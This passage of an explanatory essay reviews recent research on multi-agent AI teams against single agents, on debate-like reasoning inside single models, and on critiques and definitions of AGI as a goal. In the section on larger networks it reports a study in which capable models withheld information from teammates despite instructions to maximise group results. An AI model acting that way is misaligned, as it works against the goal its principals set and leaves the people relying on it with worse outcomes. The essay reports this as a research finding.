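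The theorem guarantees only that the best *possible* reader of C does at least as well as the best possible reader of M. Real models have limited computing power, and a message can save them work. For example, a note that 8,633 is 89 × 97 adds no information to the number, but an agent that needs the factors no longer has to compute them.

Real models also lose track of long or confusing material. To imitate this, Tran and Kiela replaced some of the words in the context with random ones. The single agent did better with 30% of the words replaced, but the sequential team did clearly better with 70% replaced. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent still did better.

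### Nine studies pooled

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examines nine published studies covering 516 team set-ups. Some of the studies compared teams with both one attempt by a single agent and several independent attempts. The team beat the single attempt in 123 of these comparisons, but in 53 of those it did not beat the repeated attempts.

Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than a single agent given repeated attempts or an equal budget, and failed to outscore it in 74% of comparisons. Some of the clearest results in favor of teams come from Tran and Kiela's tests with a 100-token budget, where the sequential and debating teams beat the single agent by an average of 7.7 points. With budgets of 500 tokens or more, the same teams trailed by 1.2 to 3.5 points.

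These averages don't describe teams in general. Six of the nine studies set out to check claims about teams sceptically, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 set-ups. The analysis includes only the software and typed-command tasks from Kim, Gu and colleagues' work, so it omits the financial analysis on which teams did best. The result is much better evidence that comparing teams with a single attempt is unfair than that teams usually lose.

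Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Five copies debated exam questions for three rounds and got 56.7% right, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate attempts got 58.1% right, using about 14,000 tokens. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. After debating, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when five copies answered separately.

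All five copies had seen the same question, so they had little to tell each other. Communication should matter most when agents have different evidence, as they did in another task. Each of five agents saw four shared clues pointing to the wrong candidate and two of six private clues pointing to the right one.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Five agents vote without talking | 7.7% |
| Five agents debate | 18.2% |
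| Five agents debate, but receive messages about other questions | 24.8% |
| Random guess among four candidates | 25% |
| One agent sees all the clues | 92.5% |

Debate did better than voting but worse than guessing. The agents mentioned all their private clues on only 6% of questions, so they mostly persuaded each other of what the shared clues suggested. Irrelevant messages may have done less harm because they didn't repeat the misleading evidence. The test used a small model released in 2024, so we can't infer how current models would do, but it shows that agents can communicate poorly even when dividing information among them gives them a reason to communicate.

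### A debate inside one model

Some of the benefits of debate may not require a team. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning that models write before they answer. The group includes James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who also argue that intelligence is social.

The study compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models built from the same bases, on 8,262 problems. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the reasoning for four signs of conversation: asking and answering questions, changing perspective, disagreeing, and reconciling different views. After allowing for the length of the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21.3 points more likely to contain changes of perspective.

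Gemini also estimated how many voices took part. To check its accuracy, the researchers gave it 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the true number of speakers. It matched 82% of the text to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

This shows that Gemini can tell real speakers apart, but not that a model's reasoning contains several speakers. Every debate had at least two speakers, so the debates couldn't show how often Gemini detects several speakers in one person's writing. It might do so, for example, when a mathematician writes "No, that's wrong" halfway through a proof.

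The researchers then manipulated the conversation directly. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler patterns, or features. One feature tends to become active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. The researchers strengthened this feature in a small version of DeepSeek-R1 while it solved number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

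Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. All four signs of conversation became more common when the feature was stronger, but the model also checked its answers and abandoned failed approaches more often. Strengthening a random conversational feature raised accuracy only about four points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Most of the gain may therefore come from a habit of stopping to check, which people can have without imagining a conversation.

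The researchers found further evidence when they trained another small model. They rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format, and it began asking itself questions and disagreeing with itself. Before the same training, they gave some models examples of dialogues and others examples of one voice solving the same problems. After 40 steps, the dialogue group got 38% right and the other group 28%. A model without either kind of preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue group, so the dialogues sped up learning but weren't essential.

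Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether this reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion. Either way, it takes only one model, and each voice can draw on everything the others have written instead of relying on summaries.

### Larger teams and longer projects

Adding agents doesn't reliably make a team better. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of one to eight copies of the same model. Adding agents never helped small models, while larger ones usually improved at first and then got worse. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B got 61% of algebra questions right with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers kept the total length of text constant, so the decline wasn't simply the result of having more to read. However, they used only 17 questions per subject and repeated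 each test three times, so the rise from 61% to 73% was six more correct answers out of 51.

Results for teams on more open-ended work are mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models did worse at coding together than one did alone. Hu, Jiang and colleagues found in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* that teams of agents did better at creative problem-solving than single agents, and much better than human teams. The study compared 4,541 ideas from AI teams with 341 from human teams. Creative work may suit teams because a group can produce many bad ideas and still succeed if it recognises a good one.

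None of these experiments tested hundreds of agents on a project that takes months. Li and colleagues describe an earlier system, MacNet, that grew to hundreds or thousands of agents by limiting which agents exchanged information. Its performance rose as it grew, following an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off. That is encouraging for large teams, but it doesn't show that a thousand agents could run a research programme.

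On a long project, comparing a team with a single agent at equal computation may also be wrong. Suppose a project takes one agent 1,000 hours, of which 100 hours have to happen in sequence. A hundred agents could share the other 900 hours and finish the project in 109, ignoring the time they spend coordinating. Even if they used twice as much computation as the single agent, a company with a deadline might pay for it. But no number of agents could finish in under 100 hours, so adding agents eventually stops helping even if they coordinate perfectly.

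### From nine agents to an economy

The largest teams that Kim, Gu and colleagues tested had nine agents. They fitted a formula for the number of turns a team takes, 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents. It gives about 157 turns for ten agents. For a million agents it would give about 60 billion, or 60,000 each, which mainly shows that the formula should not be extended to an economy. Agents in a market could rely on prices instead of most of the messages that teammates exchange.

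The experiments also leave out one of the main reasons economies have many members, which is that no one member can have all the information. Hospitals can't publish their patients' records, and companies keep their plans secret. Tran and Kiela's argument depends on a single agent being able to see everything the team sees, so it doesn't apply when the law or competition prevents this. In such cases a network of agents might be the only way to do the work, even if one agent with all the data would do it better.

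But agents in a large network would still have to share what they can. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* tested eight models on tasks where agents lost nothing by helping others and had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. So more intelligent agents may not be better team members unless developers train them to cooperate.

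Small rewards for sharing greatly helped the models that had been withholding information, and clear rules for communication roughly doubled the results of those that had struggled with the task itself. This gives some support to Tomašev and colleagues' idea of governing agents through markets and rules. But the agents in the experiment had a common goal, while agents working for rival companies would often have good reasons to withhold information.

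## Is AGI too vague to be a goal?

Some researchers want the field to stop aiming at AGI, not to find a better test for it. Critics of the goal make three different claims: that it is *incoherent*, because nothing could fit the description; that it is *unhelpful*, because it doesn't help anyone decide what to do; and that it is *harmful*, because pursuing or talking about it makes things worse. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a cigarette company's sales target is coherent and gives the staff clear guidance, but meeting it harms people.

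Critics often support one claim with evidence for another. For example, the dozens of definitions of "AGI" show that the word is ambiguous, but each definition could still be coherent.

### Is "general intelligence" a contradiction?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case that AGI is incoherent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, is a co-author.

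Goldfeder and colleagues start from the premise that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and people don't notice the many things they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but chess programs play far better. The researchers conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans as a species are bad at it.

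The chess example confuses level with generality. It shows that people play chess at a low level compared with machines, but Carlsen can also hold a conversation and learn a new card game, which a chess program can't. Echolocation, which some animals use to navigate by sound, is a better example of a limit on human generality, because people can hardly do it at all.

The next premise is that an intelligence doesn't have to be general to be extremely useful, since humans are useful. This is hard to dispute. Goldfeder and colleagues then argue that nobody agrees on what AGI means. They sort definitions into eight possible kinds, by whether an AI must already be able to do the tasks or only learn them, and by whether the tasks are anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

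They also argue that the existing definitions all fail at least one of three requirements. A goal must be achievable and consistent (a definition of "general" intelligence has to be truly general), and people must be able to measure progress towards it. They reject Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as unachievable, Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of a well-educated adult as inconsistent, and the definition in OpenAI's charter as impossible to assess, because the list of tasks would never stop growing.

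Their case against truly general intelligence relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which, roughly, no learning method is best for every problem. Suppose a program has to predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, and every possible string is equally likely. Whatever the program has seen so far, the next digit will be 0 half the time, so every method of prediction does equally well.

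The real world contains patterns, and methods that look for simple ones do better than methods that don't. Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments more weight for this reason. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that nobody can build an agent with the highest possible score, but a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it.

LeCun had already made the point about humans in December 2025, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that brains are extremely general because they could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

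Both sides can be right, because they use "general" differently. A general store sells many kinds of goods, but not everything. If "general" means "broad" in this way, humans qualify and a machine could too. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are only arguing about a word. They reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that treating humans as the model of generality encourages developers to imitate people instead of building AI for things people can't do. That is a good reason to choose a more ambitious goal than AGI, but it doesn't show that AGI is incoherent.

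### Adaptability as the new target

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. Their view is close to Chollet's view of intelligence, but they refuse to call intelligence general and don't want to use human performance as the benchmark.

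They expect specialists to do the work. For example, one AI should fold proteins and a different one should fold laundry, because a system that divides its resources between the two will probably do worse at each than a specialist would. It is less clear which system would count as the SAI. If it is the protein specialist, it can't adapt to every human task. If it is the learning system that produces the specialists, one system can master anything people do, which is more general than most definitions of AGI require.

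Measuring learning speed runs into the same problems as AGI. The ranking of systems depends on the mix of tasks, as Majumdar argued about AGI. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in 1 hour and plumbing in 99, while another learns each in 40. The first is slower on average, at 50 hours, but it would be much faster on a test made up mostly of office work. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful, and suggest that economic value or social agreement might decide it.

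Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, tries to set a more exact goal, which is a system that needs no *hyperparameters* (settings that people choose, such as how fast a model learns) and performs competitively on a diverse range of tasks. The first half of this definition is precise because anyone can count settings. But "competitively" and "diverse" are as vague as "human-level" and "broad", and a customer may not care how many settings the developer had to choose.

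### Six traps

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI is a bad goal for a research community because it worsens six existing problems, which they call traps. They don't argue that AGI is impossible, and they deliberately avoid defining it.

The *illusion of consensus* arises when people use the same word and assume they have the same goal. A laboratory that wants to automate office work and one that wants to reproduce the human mind can both say they are working on AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think disagreement is a problem when a shared word hides it, but not in itself. They cite the argument that disputes over what "privacy" means help the concept keep up with new technology.

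Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the、term *supercharging bad science* for the way vague goals make claims hard to refute. A researcher looking for signs of AGI can treat almost any good result as one. For example, one research team described a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that researchers use everyday words like this without checking whether the model has anything like the human ability. They also complain that researchers explore freely and then present the results as if they had tested a hypothesis chosen in advance.

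*Presuming value-neutrality* means treating a goal as purely technical when it depends on what people value. Calling someone intelligent, like calling someone healthy, partly expresses approval. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as a definition that ignores this. The criticism is a little harsh, since Legg and Hutter are open about weighting environments by simplicity. The value judgement comes when somebody decides that a high score on their measure is a goal worth pursuing.

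In a *goal lottery*, researchers adopt goals because of luck or money. Neural networks became popular again in the 2010s partly because the available chips happened to suit them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think commercial incentives explain the charter's focus on economic value better than scientific merit does. They are wary even of Chollet's ARC puzzles, which were meant to encourage new ideas but gave researchers another leaderboard to compete on.

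Developers who promise a system that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for. This is called *generality debt*, after technical debt, the shortcuts in software that take more work to fix later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality", including variety of tasks, of data and of goals, and say that most papers don't specify which one they use. Vague generality also makes safety testing harder. Engineers can test a lift with the heaviest load it will carry, but they can't test a system under normal operating conditions if it is meant for everything.

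The last trap, *normalised exclusion*, is leaving people out of decisions about AI. Those left out include the communities AI affects, experts in other fields, and researchers who can't afford enormous amounts of computing. A company that expects its model to replace doctors has less reason to ask doctors how the model should work.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations: choose much more specific goals, pursue many goals by many methods, and include more people in choosing them. They cite Hong and Page's theorem on diverse groups in support of variety, but Thompson's criticism of the theorem makes it weak support. The case for specific goals is stronger, because a team that sets out to detect a particular cancer in scans can find out whether it has succeeded, and other people can check the result.

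But the traps aren't unique to AGI. Without the term, researchers would still chase benchmark scores and computing would still be expensive. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say only that AGI makes these problems worse. They support this with examples and argument but don't measure the effect, so it is hard to tell how much would improve if everyone dropped the term.

They also respond to the argument that the field needs a better definition of AGI, not a different goal. They concede that Morris and colleagues avoid some of the traps by separating the disagreements about AGI, and that other attempts might too. But they think the term carries too much hype for careful researchers to rescue. They also think people want AGI as a goal mainly because it promises one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals.

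If the field insists on a single goal, critics of pursuing AGI suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is a better goal, but it is no more precise than AGI, because people have long disagreed about what benefits human beings.

### A milestone nobody could act on

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think companies might well build something that meets a definition of AGI, but that doing so wouldn't matter much. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out their general view. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will transform the economy over decades, because inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them all take time. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

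They applied this view to AGI a month later, in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. The atomic bomb was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project because everyone could see the explosion and its effects were immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AGI to arrive so visibly or have such immediate effects. If a company announced AGI tomorrow, businesses would still have to work out what the system was good for, and governments would face the same risks as the day before.

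Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each. Definitions based on impact, such as the charter's, describe the state of the world as well as the AI. However capable an AI is, it can't do everything a medical researcher does unless people let it run experiments on patients. Definitions based on a system's internal workings, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, are very hard to test. Definitions based on behaviour encourage developers to beat benchmarks without making anything useful. They conclude that people will be able to recognise AGI only in retrospect.

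The objection to impact-based definitions goes too far. Researchers can't observe an AI doing every job, but they can test it on a sample of real work, as Mazeika and colleagues did with freelance projects. A large rise in scores on such a test would be worth acting on. For example, a government might fund retraining even if companies took 20 years to adopt the technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor's bigger claim, that new AI abilities are slow to have an impact, is weakest inside AI companies. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and retrain staff before it uses a new system, but an AI company can use its own model for research as soon as it is ready. If that led to recursive improvement, progress could speed up before the rest of the economy had adapted. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this might happen and want early warning of it, but they say definitions of AGI don't provide that warning,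 because AGI could arrive long before or long after recursive improvement.

This exception has become more prominent in their work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a leading machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They plan to use newer models to repeat their first tests, in which expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

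Software development provides some evidence for their view. In a 2026 note, Narayanan pointed out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and release new features only moderately faster. Narayanan expects the same in other fields, where AI may take over every task that people can specify clearly while humans do the work between those tasks.

A 2026 reply, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned against adopting their view out of disappointment with a single model, GPT-5. By the same reasoning, one impressive model wouldn't refute their view.

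They do call superintelligence incoherent. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their argument that "intelligence" is a slippery concept and should be split into capability and power. Capability is what a system can do when given a task, and power is what it can change in the world, which depends on the access people give it. For example, a model that can plan a bank robbery perfectly can't rob a bank if it has no way to act.

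This distinction is useful, but it doesn't make superintelligence incoherent. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by capability alone, as outperforming tens of thousands of experts. Whether people could keep such a system from gaining power is an important but separate question.

### Who benefits from the word?

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Hanna and the linguist Bender argue that the term "AGI" is harmful. They call it a vague name for a technology that will supposedly bring endless abundance, and say the vagueness helps technology executives collect billions in private and public money while avoiding accountability.

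Hanna and Bender argue that the promise of AGI makes it seem reasonable to leave hard problems to machines. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has said that people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender argue that the promise of AGI also makes drastic social change seem inevitable. The investor Marc Andreessen has predicted that AI will "crash wages" but make goods almost free, and Sam Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of computing power. They also say that promises of AGI helped to justify a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed.

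The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* criticizes people who warn about AGI as well as enthusiasts, arguing that both reinforce the idea of an AI with supreme abilities.

These examples show that powerful people use AGI to argue for things they want, but not that the term caused the policies, which might have found supporters under the name "AI" or "innovation". Hanna and Bender also assume that chatbots are good only at predicting words. That is much harder to defend now that models have helped to prove major mathematical theorems. If AGI is close, a politician who plans for it isn't necessarily covering anything up.

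Their criticism is strongest when a company asks for something now in return for a benefit it can't define. A company that promises AGI can always say it has arrived or is nearly here, so it is harder to hold to its promise than one that promises to cure a disease. But abandoning the word could reduce accountability too. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence could quote what the companies said they were trying to build, which would have been harder if the companies had talked only about better products.

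### Why has no definition won?

In the 1950s the philosopher W. B. Gallie described *essentially contested concepts*, such as art and democracy, whose proper use people never stop disputing. These concepts are complicated and open to revision, and applying one to something is partly a way of praising it. Two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because they value different things about democracy. Aguilera Briones applies the idea to AGI. Two researchers can similarly agree on what a model does and disagree about whether it is "intelligent".

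One of Gallie's conditions is that people who disagree about a concept all recognise some shared example of it. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets this condition. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that it is general.

Unlike democracy, AGI has some quite practical definitions. For example, the question of whether AI can do 90% of remote jobs at a given price has an answer. Gallie's idea explains why that answer won't settle what deserves to be called "general intelligence", but people who care only about jobs can ignore that dispute.

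People also change the standard for AGI. When machines began to pass for human in typed conversation, many researchers decided that the Turing test had never measured intelligence. Such a change can be reasonable even if it looks like cheating, because a test sometimes turns out to measure less than people thought. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote Chollet, who makes changing the test part of the definition. He says AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tests that are easy for humans and impossible for AI. By that definition, being able to make such a test is evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, rather than an excuse for denying that it has.

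Companies can lower their standard for AGI as well as raise it, and they have reasons to lower it. According to the AI Snake Oil essay, declaring AGI could help a company attract customers, investors and staff, while failing to deliver it after years of promises could hurt its valuation. For years, a declaration would also have changed what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

Researchers have interests too, though usually smaller ones. Goldfeder and colleagues think SAI points towards *world models*, which learn to predict how a situation will develop and which LeCun has long promoted. They criticise language models because errors build up as a model writes one token after another. If each token had a 1% chance of ruining the answer, a 500-token answer would have less than a 1% chance of being right (0.99⁵⁰⁰). But this calculation assumes that models never correct their mistakes, and reasoning models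 often do. None of this makes SAI a bad definition, but LeCun has an interest in the field adopting a goal that favours his own methods.

No single definition of AGI is likely to be best for everyone, even people with no stake in the answer, because they use definitions for different things. Aguilera Briones points out that forecasters want something they can predict from measurable trends. Regulators worried about danger want a threshold that triggers early, even if it sets off some false alarms, but a court enforcing a contract can't accept any, since each one would cost somebody money.

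### Testing a claim before testing the machine

Aguilera Briones proposes a framework for checking whether a definition of AGI is clear enough to settle a public claim about it. The framework rates a definition as low, partial or high on each of five requirements, and deliberately gives no total score. The table applies these requirements to the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Its scores are those Aguilera Briones gives performance-based definitions, the group to which the claim belongs.

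| Requirement | Score | Problem with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A test with a clear result | Partial | People can score the AI on any given tasks, but nobody has said which tasks, or how many are "many" |
| Breadth that people can't adjust afterwards | Low | Whoever makes the claim can pick the tasks AI is good at |
| A clear position on autonomy | Low | It is unclear whether the AI may rely on a person to direct it |
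| A clear standard of comparison | Low | Performance-based definitions usually leave "human" unspecified |
| Stability over time | Low | People can add or remove tasks once they know the results |

The score for comparison seems too harsh for this claim, which does mention a well-educated adult but doesn't specify whether the AI has to beat that adult on average or on every important ability. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase and require the full range of abilities, so the claim applies their demanding standard to a selection of tasks.

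The framework also includes an audit of who controls the definition: who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who can change the rules. The answers don't make a claim true or false. But when OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, OpenAI had built the model, published most of its scores and written the best-known definition of AGI, which is a good reason to want outside testing.

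Someone could make the claim testable by being more specific, for example by saying that a particular model, with no human help after the instructions, will match the median of 1,000 university graduates on each of 50 tasks that an independent panel has already chosen. People could still disagree about whether a model that passed was an AGI, because the framework checks whether a definition is usable, not whether it identifies the right thing.

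No definition in Aguilera Briones's comparison scores high on all five requirements. The charter's definition scores partial on every one. The definitions by Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues do best, each with three high scores and two partial ones. Nobody has yet checked whether independent judges would agree on the scores, so other people may score the definitions differently.

Aguilera Briones is also concerned about countries that must use definitions written elsewhere. The 19 countries in a Latin American index account for about 6.6% of the world's economic output but receive only about 1.12% of its AI investment, so they have little influence over the companies and standards bodies that set thresholds. Shared definitions do let countries compare results and save them the work of writing their own. Aguilera Briones therefore wants governments to be able to examine, challenge and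 reject imported definitions, rather than write every definition themselves.

### Does a destination need an address?

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answers the charge of vagueness by comparing AGI to a driver's destination, which can be clear from afar and vague close up. Someone leaving Edinburgh can head for "London" and take all the right motorways, and won't need a street until they reach the outskirts.

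Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, makes a similar argument but draws the more critical conclusion that it is time to drop the term. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when programs could each do only one thing, such as filter spam, the term usefully pointed towards something much broader. If AI had then improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, its abilities are so uneven that today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others.

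The vagueness of AGI therefore becomes more of a problem as researchers get closer to it. In 2005, the goal was useful because it led researchers to work on systems that could learn many things instead of a slightly better chess program. Today the leading companies already build general models, and the goal no longer helps them choose among improving memory, robotics or scientific creativity, because each matters more under some definitions of AGI than others.

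A rough goal can still motivate people and lead to specific successes. DeepMind's founders set out to build general intelligence, and the company also produced AlphaFold, which has one well-defined task. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could reply that biologists might have got more such tools, sooner, if less of the money had gone into general systems, but there is no way to test this.

For policy, Toner recommends naming the specific change one expects to matter. She suggests AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and AI that deserves moral consideration. These could arrive in any order. An AI might automate AI research while still being unable to run a power station, so a law triggered by "AGI" could take effect too late to address the dangers of automated research, or long before AI can sustain itself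 without people.

Toner still finds "superintelligence" a useful term because it describes AI far enough beyond today's. Even for AI that advanced, Narayanan prefers a more specific target for regulation, a closed loop in which AI improves AI without people involved. Inspectors could look for such a loop inside a company, but they would struggle to measure whether a system was vastly smarter than everyone.

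Specific thresholds also have gaps. A company could keep its research loop technically open by having one employee approve each new model without understanding it. Regulators would have to define how much a person must know and be able to stop, which is difficult, but they could check it by watching how the company works. A list of dangerous abilities can also leave out one that nobody has thought of, so regulators would still need broad tests of what new models can do, even if no law mentioned AGI.
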